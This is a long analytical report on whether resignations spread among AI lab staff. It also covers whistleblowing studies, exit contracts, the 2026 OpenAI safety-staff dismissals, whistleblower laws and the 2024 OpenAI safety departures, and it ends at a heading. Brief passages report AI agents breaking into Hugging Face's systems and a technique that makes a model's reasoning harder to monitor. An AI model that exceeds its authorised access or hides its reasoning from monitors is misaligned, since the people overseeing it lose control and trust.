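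Layoffs led to almost ten times as many quits as resignations did. When an employer lays people off, everyone in the shop finds out at once and learns that their own jobs are insecure. A shared event like this can therefore lead far more people to quit than a colleague's choice to leave can. For example, a burst of departures at an AI lab after a restructuring would be weak evidence that researchers were following each other.

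The effect of a dismissal depends on how colleagues interpret it. According to Sajjadiani, strong performers tend to stay longer after an employer fires somebody disruptive, but they start to leave if it fires another strong performer without a clear reason. If a lab dismisses a critic, staff who regard that person as a valued colleague may react differently from those who accept management's account. The Conversation's *Is quitting contagious?* describes a smaller study of 201 car salespeople at 93 dealerships, which also found that the effect of a departure depended on who left and on the remaining employee's relationship with the manager.

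In the data on shops, quits follow other quits, which is better evidence of peer influence than a single survey. But steadily worsening conditions at a shop would produce the same sequence even if employees didn't influence each other.

### Why similar behaviour does not prove influence

The economist Charles Manski gave the standard account of this difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. Researchers who compare people with their peer group are like someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together but doesn't know how mirrors work, and so can't tell which is causing the other to move.

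We can't tell from departure rates alone whether people quit because their colleagues did. Suppose 30% of one team at a lab quits in a year and 10% of another does. Perhaps nobody influenced anybody, and the first team had a worse manager. Or perhaps only 15% and 5% would have quit without any influence, but each percentage point of quitting in a team raised each member's chance of quitting by half a point. That influence would double both figures, giving the same 30% and 10%.

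The problem remains even if researchers measure people's views. Let *q* be a person's chance of quitting and *z* that person's level of worry about safety. Let *Q* and *Z* be the team averages of each. A simple model is

*q* = *a* + *bQ* + *cZ* + *dz*.

Here *b* is the effect of colleagues' quitting, *c* is the effect of working among worried people, and *d* is the effect of a person's own worry. Averaging over the whole team and solving for *Q* gives

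*Q* = [*a* + (*c* + *d*)*Z*] / (1 − *b*).

In this model, *Q* depends only on *Z*, so quitting on a team rises in exact proportion to worry among its members. Comparing teams therefore cannot separate the effect of colleagues leaving from the effect of having worried colleagues.

Colleagues also resemble each other for reasons other than influence. They share a boss and go through the same reorganisations and safety incidents. They have often chosen the same team because they already thought alike, which is especially likely in safety research. At a lab, people hired in the same month may also gain full ownership of their shares on the same date, so several who had independently planned for years to leave could go at the same time.

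### Two ways around the problem

One solution is to put people together at random. Rosaz, Slonim and Villeval (2015), in *Quitting and Peer Effects at Work*, gave 104 French students a tedious arithmetic task. After 15 compulsory minutes, they could stop at any point during the next hour. Some worked alone and others in pairs. The researchers avoided inviting students from the same school, so that partners were unlikely to know each other. Some pairs had to work in silence, with a partition between them, while others could talk.

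Students in pairs stopped working at more similar times than chance would predict, especially when they could talk. The typical gap between partners, measured as a standard deviation, was about nine and a half minutes among pairs who talked and 15 to 16 minutes among silent pairs. Rosaz and colleagues estimated what chance would produce by generating 30,000 sets of imaginary pairs from the students who had worked alone. The talking pairs had a smaller gap than any of those sets.

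However, students with a partner didn't stop earlier on average than those working alone. Those who could talk were more likely to keep working after the compulsory period, and none of the pairs discussed when to stop. Peers affected when people stopped without increasing the number who did, and pleasant company kept some people working. A cluster of resignations at a lab could likewise be made up of people who would have left anyway, some of whom waited for one another.

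The experiment had only 13 pairs in each condition, and the difference between talking and silent pairs was statistically significant on some measures but not all. The researchers also removed the partition between the pairs who could talk, so seeing each other may have affected their decisions too. Stopping a dull task an hour early is also a much smaller decision than leaving a career.

The other approach uses events that change who works together for reasons unrelated to anyone's plans. *Does Mobility Beget Mobility?* (Lin and Mo, 2025) used German employment records, which show the exact days people worked at each firm, to study whether workers were more likely to move into an industry if their colleagues had worked in it before. To separate influence from shared circumstances, the study compared colleagues who were at the firm at the same time as the worker with people who were there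 in different years. The second group had a similar employer but could not have talked to the worker at the time. The study also looked at what happened after a colleague unexpectedly died or retired.

Lin and Mo found that having more colleagues from an industry made people more likely to move there and more responsive to its wages. They suggest that colleagues pass on information about pay and help with skills or contacts. Their study covers where people go, not whether they leave, but it is still useful for AI labs because many researchers who leave one lab join another. A former Anthropic employee at Google DeepMind could make it easier for a colleague to move to Anthropic, even if the two never discussed safety.

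### How to test for contagion at a lab

The total number of departures will rarely show whether one resignation caused others, so more detailed observations would help. If Anthropic loses 370 to 580 people a year, as the retention figures suggest, it loses about 31 to 48 a month, and that number would typically vary by six or seven through chance alone. If one resignation caused 0.23 others, as in the shops, the effect would be invisible in the monthly total, and even five extra departures would be hard to notice.

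| What to observe | If colleagues influenced one another | If a shared cause explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Which members of the same team leave | Mostly people who talked with the first leaver or read the statement | People with and without such contact, about equally |
| When later leavers began to prepare | After they heard about the first departure | Often before it, as dated job applications or draft letters would show |
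| What happens at a similar team that faced the same event but had no early resignation | Fewer people leave | About as many people leave |
| What follows when someone leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a family move | Colleagues may still become readier to leave | Little changes |
| What happens after a random group learns its colleagues' true views | That group behaves differently from the others | Both groups behave alike |

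None of these tests is perfect. People tend to befriend those who think like them, so a leaver's friends might go because they had the same worries from the start. A survey of everyone's views before the first departure would help rule that out. An unrelated departure can show whether people miss a colleague enough to leave, but not whether a resignation letter persuades anybody. Someone who had applied for other jobs in March and resigned after a friend did in May might never have left without the friend's example.

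Both explanations can be right. A safety incident may lead one researcher to leave, and that departure may then persuade a colleague who was already considering leaving over the same incident. The useful question is then how many people would have left, and when, if the first researcher had stayed quiet.

### What one ally does for a dissenter

Experiments give clearer evidence on speaking up. Solomon Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that people in his line-matching studies made about a quarter as many errors from following the group when one partner answered correctly. They also followed the group less when a dissenter gave a different wrong answer.

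Asch also tested what happens when people lose an ally. When the ally answered correctly at first and then began to agree with the majority, subjects went back to conforming about as much as if they had never had an ally. In another version, the ally left the room partway through, supposedly for an appointment. Errors rose then too, but by less. This suggests that a critic who resigns may still make colleagues somewhat more willing to dissent, though less than a critic who stays, and that a critic who publicly recants may discourage others more than one who resigns.

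The comparison is limited because Asch's subjects could see the right answer for themselves, whereas nobody can directly observe the probability of an AI catastrophe. The subjects also risked only a moment's embarrassment in front of strangers.

Inaction can spread as well. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), smoke entered a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Many of those with the actors decided the smoke was harmless, partly because nobody else seemed concerned.

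However, when Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. The danger in those cases was plain to everyone. An unclear warning sign in a test result gives people much more room to assume that nothing is wrong.

### What people say they would do

Research on whistleblowing covers riskier decisions. *The Sound of Silence* quotes a common definition of whistleblowing, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices". This can include a researcher who speaks out about a legal AI project they think is reckless, although most studies deal with fraud and similar misconduct.

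*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people intended to report the wrongdoing than to whether they actually did.

One likely reason is that people can state an intention on a questionnaire without imagining in detail the manager's reaction, the lost friendships or the mortgage payments. Someone who likes to appear principled may also give principled answers to every question, which would make attitudes and intentions look more closely connected than they are. Oelrich (2021) noted in *Intention without action* that researchers kept repeating the worry that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones, but had done little since 2005 to test it.

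Because of this gap, if 40% of lab employees said in a survey that they would speak publicly after a safety failure, it would be a mistake to expect 40% to do it. A better survey would also ask what they did the last time they had a serious concern, whom they told, and what happened next.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that features of the workplace might be the best predictors of retaliation, so an employee's personal qualities may offer little protection in a hostile organisation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

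That figure comes from serious cases that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how often employers punish staff who raise a concern internally. But colleagues hear about the famous cases, so someone deciding whether to speak may expect retaliation to be more common than it is, unless people who raised concerns without trouble are willing to talk about it.

### What happens when people learn what their peers think

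The best experiment on correcting a mistaken belief about peers took place in a very different setting, among 500 young married men in Riyadh (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, *Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). At the time, husbands in Saudi Arabia typically had the final say on whether their wives worked. In anonymous answers, 87% of the men said women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many of the other men in their session agreed.

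The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among those told the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men told the true figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and more had interviewed for one. The difference in employment was small and not statistically significant.

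Because the researchers chose at random who received the information, shared circumstances can't explain the difference. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence than a study of who quits after whom. But about two thirds of the informed men still chose the gift card. Some had other reasons for their choice, and learning that other people agreed with them didn't remove those reasons.

Researchers at an AI lab already know that their colleagues fear a catastrophe, so the belief most worth correcting is probably about how those colleagues would regard someone who criticizes the lab or quits.

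### Software engineers and machine learning researchers

Studies of technology workers are closer to the subject, but they rely mostly on self-reports. For *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. The practitioners' concerns ranged from bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Even fairly powerful engineers often felt unable to resolve their concerns, because their own circumstances were insecure or their organisation's incentives discouraged it. Widder and colleagues argued that engineers needed more collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as training to recognise them.

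The participants were not a random sample of engineers, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. It does show that silence may have little to do with misjudging what colleagues think. An engineer might know that the whole team shares a concern and still say nothing because none of them can change the decision.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They found that 68% thought AI safety should be a higher priority. Many of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons said they would avoid such a project if their employer took it up, and some said they would resign or threaten to. Stated intentions like these predict action poorly. The researchers answered in 2019, before ChatGPT, and only about one in six of those invited took part.

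### What carries over to AI labs

The effects measured in shops and restaurants probably differ in size from those at AI labs. A shop assistant who quits can often find similar work at similar pay, while a lab researcher may give up shares worth far more than a year's salary, which should make copying a colleague's exit less common. But a sought-after researcher may have several offers from rival labs, and a friend who has already moved can arrange an introduction. Overall turnover doesn't show which matters more. The two companies Felps studied lost 15.4% and 12.9% of surveyed staff per year, well within the range of 7% to 21% estimated for Anthropic and OpenAI, although the reasons for leaving were surely different.

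Two patterns are more likely to carry over to AI labs. Influence seems to be strongest between people who resemble each other in role or performance, so a safety researcher's resignation should matter most to other safety researchers of similar standing. Influence also seems to begin before anyone leaves, when colleagues mention job interviews or discuss reasons to go. By the time a researcher publicly resigns, their closest colleagues may therefore have already heard the arguments and made up their minds.

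Strong beliefs could weaken or strengthen peers' influence. Felps and colleagues expected people to compare themselves with others most when a situation is new, risky or ambiguous, and working on a technology that might endanger everyone is all three. But many lab employees have spent years developing views about the danger and their own role. A researcher who believes that careful people must stay at the leading lab can consider a friend's resignation sincere but mistaken. The retail and restaurant studies provide little evidence about this, because their workers rarely had a moral argument for keeping the job.

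The findings on allies and mistaken beliefs seem more useful for predicting who will speak out than who will leave, since a colleague's support can't replace lost pay or shares. A lab could test this with a version of the Saudi experiment. It could ask staff anonymously whether they would support a colleague who criticised the company in public, ask them to guess how others answered, and tell some teams the true result a few weeks before the rest. It would be hard to stop the first teams from telling everyone else.

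## What stops worried staff from speaking or leaving?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares that they had already earned. Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means that the employee comes to own them in stages over several years. Anyone who resigns gives up the shares that have not yet vested, as is normal in the technology industry. OpenAI went further. It asked leavers to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids criticism of a current or former employer, and it threatened to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. (Strictly speaking, staff held units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's profits, but these worked much like shares.)

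### Contracts and shares

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024. The promise not to criticise OpenAI lasted for life, and people who signed it could not mention that it existed. In two cases that Piper examined, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign. OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees by excluding them from the share sales it organised. Its shares were not publicly traded, so these sales were the main way for staff to turn them into cash.

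Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it neared building AI as capable as people. He later told *The New York Times* that his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, and he expected to lose them all.

The day after Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from their promises not to disparage the company,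 except where it had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about interviews with former lab employees.

His refusal was still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. It was also unusually informative, because other people's silence was impossible to interpret. The agreements would have kept departing researchers quiet whether or not they had serious complaints. Because the agreements were secret, someone still at OpenAI who saw several safety researchers leave without criticizing it might have concluded that they had none.

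Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, to commit that any such clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

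Outsiders know much less about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used agreements to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. These agreements leave people free to criticise the company, but they make moving to a rival lab less attractive because a year is a long time to be away from AI research.

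The threat to vested shares is therefore gone, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements remain, and unvested shares still give staff a financial reason to stay, even if nobody threatens them or mentions the money. That incentive can be very strong when a company's value is rising fast. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest in equal parts every three months for four years. If the researcher wants to resign, waiting for the next vesting date would bring in another $250,000, and the same choice would come up again three months later. If the share price quadrupled, each wait would be worth $1 million.

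### Leaders who listen and carry on

People can also stay quiet because they have already raised concerns inside the company and nothing changed. On 5 October 2026, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their reasons for leaving ranged from loss of control over AI to work with the military. According to Huxiu's account, they had generally known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they had since lost trust in the people running the companies.

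Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he was on a team that studied how people could stay in control of AI systems smarter than themselves. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He said OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits of AI and so felt a need to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic talked about the risks much more openly, he said, but relied on a story in which OpenAI and China were irresponsible villains, so Anthropic had to keep racing.

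At a company that plays down extreme risks, a worried employee would have to convince colleagues that the danger is real, and may come across as gloomy or naive. At a company that already accepts the danger, colleagues can agree with the employee and treat the danger as a reason to work harder. The second company may be harder to argue with, because agreement about the risk need not change the decision to build the next model.

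Jacob Coxon gave a similar account of debate at Anthropic. Employees debated the company's direction in essays. They called themselves ants and were willing to move to duller or less prestigious jobs if the mission required it. Coxon said if both sides were polite enough, a person could tell colleagues on a video call that they were about to destroy the world, have a pleasant conversation about it, and hang up.

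In terms of Timur Kuran's model, an internal essay gives its writer the satisfaction of being honest with little loss of approval. That relieves some of the discomfort that might otherwise push the writer to speak in public. A company that encourages internal argument may therefore receive more criticism internally and less in public, even if its leaders don't intend this. It may also make better decisions, if the arguments sometimes change what it does.

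Kokotajlo told a magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. This can be more discouraging than an open refusal, because employees don't learn where the company stands and have a reason to wait a few more months before deciding whether to leave.

A case from 2026 fits his description. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, who relied on reporting by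 *The New York Times*. Staff who learned of the exchange might be encouraged to speak up because the warning had been right, or discouraged because executives had set it aside.

Staff may also have little time to press a concern. David Robinson, a safety lead who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom considered big changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

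How senior staff speak in public gives junior staff another reason for caution. In the resignation post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but also wrote, "I hear the same people express fear privately." If that is accurate, junior employees learn without being told that frank talk about extinction is acceptable in the office but unprofessional outside it.

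Kokotajlo used the phrase "moral debt" for the reasoning that he thought kept people at the labs. He had repeatedly heard the argument that the company would first gain power and become a major player, then use its power and credibility to do good, for example by supporting sensible regulation. The risks come immediately, but the company can keep postponing the promised benefits as long as a competitor is still in the race.

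### What people lose besides money

One former employee compared leaving a lab to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nothing and asking who would protect him. On their last day, researchers at a frontier lab lose a recognised position in what may be the most important industry in the world, colleagues who understand the work, and early knowledge of what the newest models can do.

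Losing access to a lab's resources also affects a safety researcher's work. Some experiments require the most capable models, access to their internal workings or large amounts of computing power, and only the labs have all three. Someone who resigns to reduce the danger may therefore be less able to study it.

Coxon said that staying at a lab was a way of coping with feeling powerless, because people there could at least watch the training of the next model and feel that they were taking part. Even researchers with no real influence over a dangerous project might find it less frightening to see it up close than to wait for news of it.

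Some people find another role outside the labs. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Examples like his may make leaving easier for others by showing that a person can keep working on the same problem outside a lab. But Brundage was already well known, and an engineer with no public profile would find it harder to do the same.

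All eight people interviewed had left, so whatever discouraged them from leaving did not stop them. They may also remember their old employers in a way that justifies leaving. Someone who stayed could credit the same polite debates with getting the company to delay a model or spend more on safety. Still, Kokotajlo and Coxon left different companies more than two years apart and described much the same experience, so one difficult manager can't explain both accounts.

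### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang managed safety programmes.

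OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October, it added that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without disclosing details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

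The three gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They denied leaking information to the press and said they believed they had stayed within the scope of their jobs when dealing with outsiders. Their cases differ.

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
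- Wang says that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and says that she reported it to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

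Before the dismissals, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin notes that the three say they never gave anyone outside the company confidential information. Without the contents, the disappearing messages are weak evidence that the researchers were hiding something, because many people who care about security use them routinely.

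The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they were working on it. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information and still leave staff who deal with an auditor unsure what the auditor may see. In a 29 October letter to Altman, House Democrats were still asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

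ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Yet none of them had publicly attacked OpenAI beforehand, and in their letter they called the company special and its investigation of the Hugging Face incident one of their proudest achievements. Their dismissal could therefore alarm colleagues more than the firing of a known critic would, since many safety researchers talk to outside experts as part of their work.

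Dismissals deter staff more when the reason for them is unclear. Suppose a researcher with $3 million in unvested shares is considering asking an outside expert about a worrying test result. If the researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of being fired for it, the expected loss is $30,000. If the dismissal of three colleagues raises that estimate to 10%, the expected loss becomes $300,000, even though the company's rules haven't changed. People who don't know what is forbidden will also avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

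The three say that this is already happening. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang said more bluntly, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". They know the people concerned, but they also have an obvious interest in the claim, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff or a count of internal complaints from before and after the dismissals. Forlini found that employees were still debating the dismissals inside OpenAI, so they had not fallen completely silent. It would help to know whether safety staff contacted METR less often in the following months, and whether they raised fewer concerns in writing.

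Some colleagues might leave instead of staying quiet, as strong performers tended to do in the shops Sajjadiani studied after a peer was fired without explanation. The dismissals would then make the remaining staff quieter and also remove some of the people most likely to speak.

### What whistleblower law covers

Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a specific law forbids it. Whistleblower laws are among the main exceptions, but most protect people who report lawbreaking, and training a model that might escape human control is legal. A researcher who thinks a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone may therefore have less protection than an accountant who reports a false invoice. Current and former lab employees made this point in a June 2024 open letter, covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*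 (Burga, 2024).

Legislators have since tried to fill the gap. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act. In the US Senate, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Grassley has proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it | Status |
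|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | In force since January 2026 |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
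| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | A bill introduced in May 2025, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

SB 53 extends only slightly beyond illegal conduct. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published promise can be illegal, and the law protects safety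 employees who report it.

Several of the people in this section would still have trouble using the law. Coxon worked on capabilities, so the law probably doesn't protect him, and it doesn't cover reporting through social media posts. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring went to people with authority over them, but they would also have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was specific and large enough, and a break-in at one company might not qualify. Korbak and Balesni worked on safety, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to an outside research group such as METR or Redwood.

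General warnings are especially hard to protect under whistleblower laws. These laws can protect someone who discloses a skipped safety test, but they offer little protection to someone who thinks a company should stop even if it runs every test. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because Coxon had revealed no hidden information about their practices. He objected to what both companies openly say they are trying to build.

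The European rules are broader in that they protect people who go public if they first reported a breach and the authorities failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so can count as a breach even if no harm has occurred. But most frontier researchers work in California, where a European law can do little to protect their jobs.

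Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, where an older law may help them more. Under Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, a worker can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken the law. The conditions are much stricter for going to the press than for telling the employer.

The proposed American law would cover far more people than SB 53, because it isn't limited to staff who work on risk. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to make them give up these rights. The law would still require a "substantial and specific danger", which a researcher could probably show more easily with a failed test result than with a general argument about superhuman AI.

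Even a good law against retaliation works slowly. Colleagues hear about a dismissal the same day, but a court may take years to rule it illegal, and few people will follow the case that long. The law is more likely to encourage staff to speak if it prevents companies from retaliating, or if employees hear about people who used it and kept their jobs.

### The labs' case

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. An employee might know about an unfixed security hole, or a way to make a model give instructions for building a weapon, and publishing either could cause the harm that safety staff want to prevent. Leaked technical secrets can also help a less careful competitor, so people who believe a careful developer needs to stay ahead will see a leak of its methods as a danger in itself.

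On 1 September 2026, *The Information* published an article, based on a leak, about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues, the dismissed researchers, wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such techniques. Leaks may also lead managers to share sensitive findings with fewer people, leaving fewer employees able to notice a problem.

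Labs also point to their internal channels. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, to give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and to tell senior officers and directors about such reports every quarter.

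A hotline is well suited to reporting a skipped test or a manager who hides a result, and staff can use it without support from colleagues. But because reports are private, ten people could each report the same worry without learning that the other nine share it. A hotline is also of little use to someone who objects to the company's whole strategy, because the directors who receive the report approved that strategy.

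Other employees stay quiet because they disagree with the critics. They may see less danger than the critics do, or think the danger is large but their company is handling it as well as anyone could. Responding to Robinson's criticism, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Bot Mutiny. By late October, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. An employee could take that pause as proof that the company responds to danger, while a critic could reply that it came only after a break-in.

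Outsiders can't tell whether a silent employee disagrees with the critics or agrees with them but is afraid to say so. One way to find out is to see what people do when a restraint is removed, and OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements comes close to such a test. Some spoke out in the following weeks, so the agreements had probably held some people back. But only a few publicly criticised the company, even though doing so no longer put their shares at risk. Some of the rest may have worried about future employers, old friends or the value of the OpenAI shares they still owned, and others presumably had no serious complaint.

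## Did departures spread from person to person at OpenAI in 2024?

OpenAI's exit contracts became public in the same week that its chief scientist and its head of alignment resigned. More safety researchers left over the following months. By August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of AGI, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work as well as people can.)

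So many exits from one small group look like turnover contagion. The case is also unusually well documented because many of those who left have explained why in posts, interviews or court.

### The Superalignment team and the board crisis

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

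That November, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who was on the board, had sent its independent directors memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) reports that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back, and that he returned within days. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the firing. He never returned to work but remained an employee until May, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Fast Company Middle East noted that Leike's name was not on the letter, so colleagues could see six months before he resigned that he differed from most of them.

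### Who left and how they explained it

The table lists people who left over the next year and later gave some public account of their views. News reports covered several of them at the time, including Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, and *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). Fortune (2024) reported where Leike and the co-founder John Schulman went. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Todor Markov gave a written declaration, quoted by Fortune (2025), and Rosie Campbell gave trial testimony in 2026, covered by the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

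| Left | Person and role | Public explanation | Next step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | None at first | Became a public critic of OpenAI | Goldman |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Told reporters he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders | Became a public critic of OpenAI | Goldman |
| 14 May 2024 | Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | Posts on X eight days later about accountability, transparency and other concerns | None named at the time | Business Insider |
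| 14 May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | A post praising OpenAI; in 2025 he testified that he had "a big new vision" | Founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival lab | CTech |
| Shortly afterwards | Jan Leike, head of alignment | "I resigned", then a critical series of posts on 17 May | Anthropic | Fortune |
| Mid-2024 | Todor Markov, researcher | A 2025 court declaration accusing Altman of lying to staff | Anthropic | Fortune |
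| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | Wanted to focus more on safe AI | Anthropic | Fortune |
| November 2024 | Richard Ngo, governance researcher | A message to colleagues, which he also posted on X | Mostly independent research | Transformer |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | A published message to colleagues, then testimony | Took a break | Piedmont Exedra |
| Late 2024 | Steven Adler, safety lead | Posts on X in January 2025 about the race to build AGI | None named at the time | Nolan |

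Others left more quietly. Goldman named Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda among those who left after Leike. Two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, also count among the departures, but they didn't choose to leave, because OpenAI had dismissed them in April.

### Too many exits for ordinary turnover

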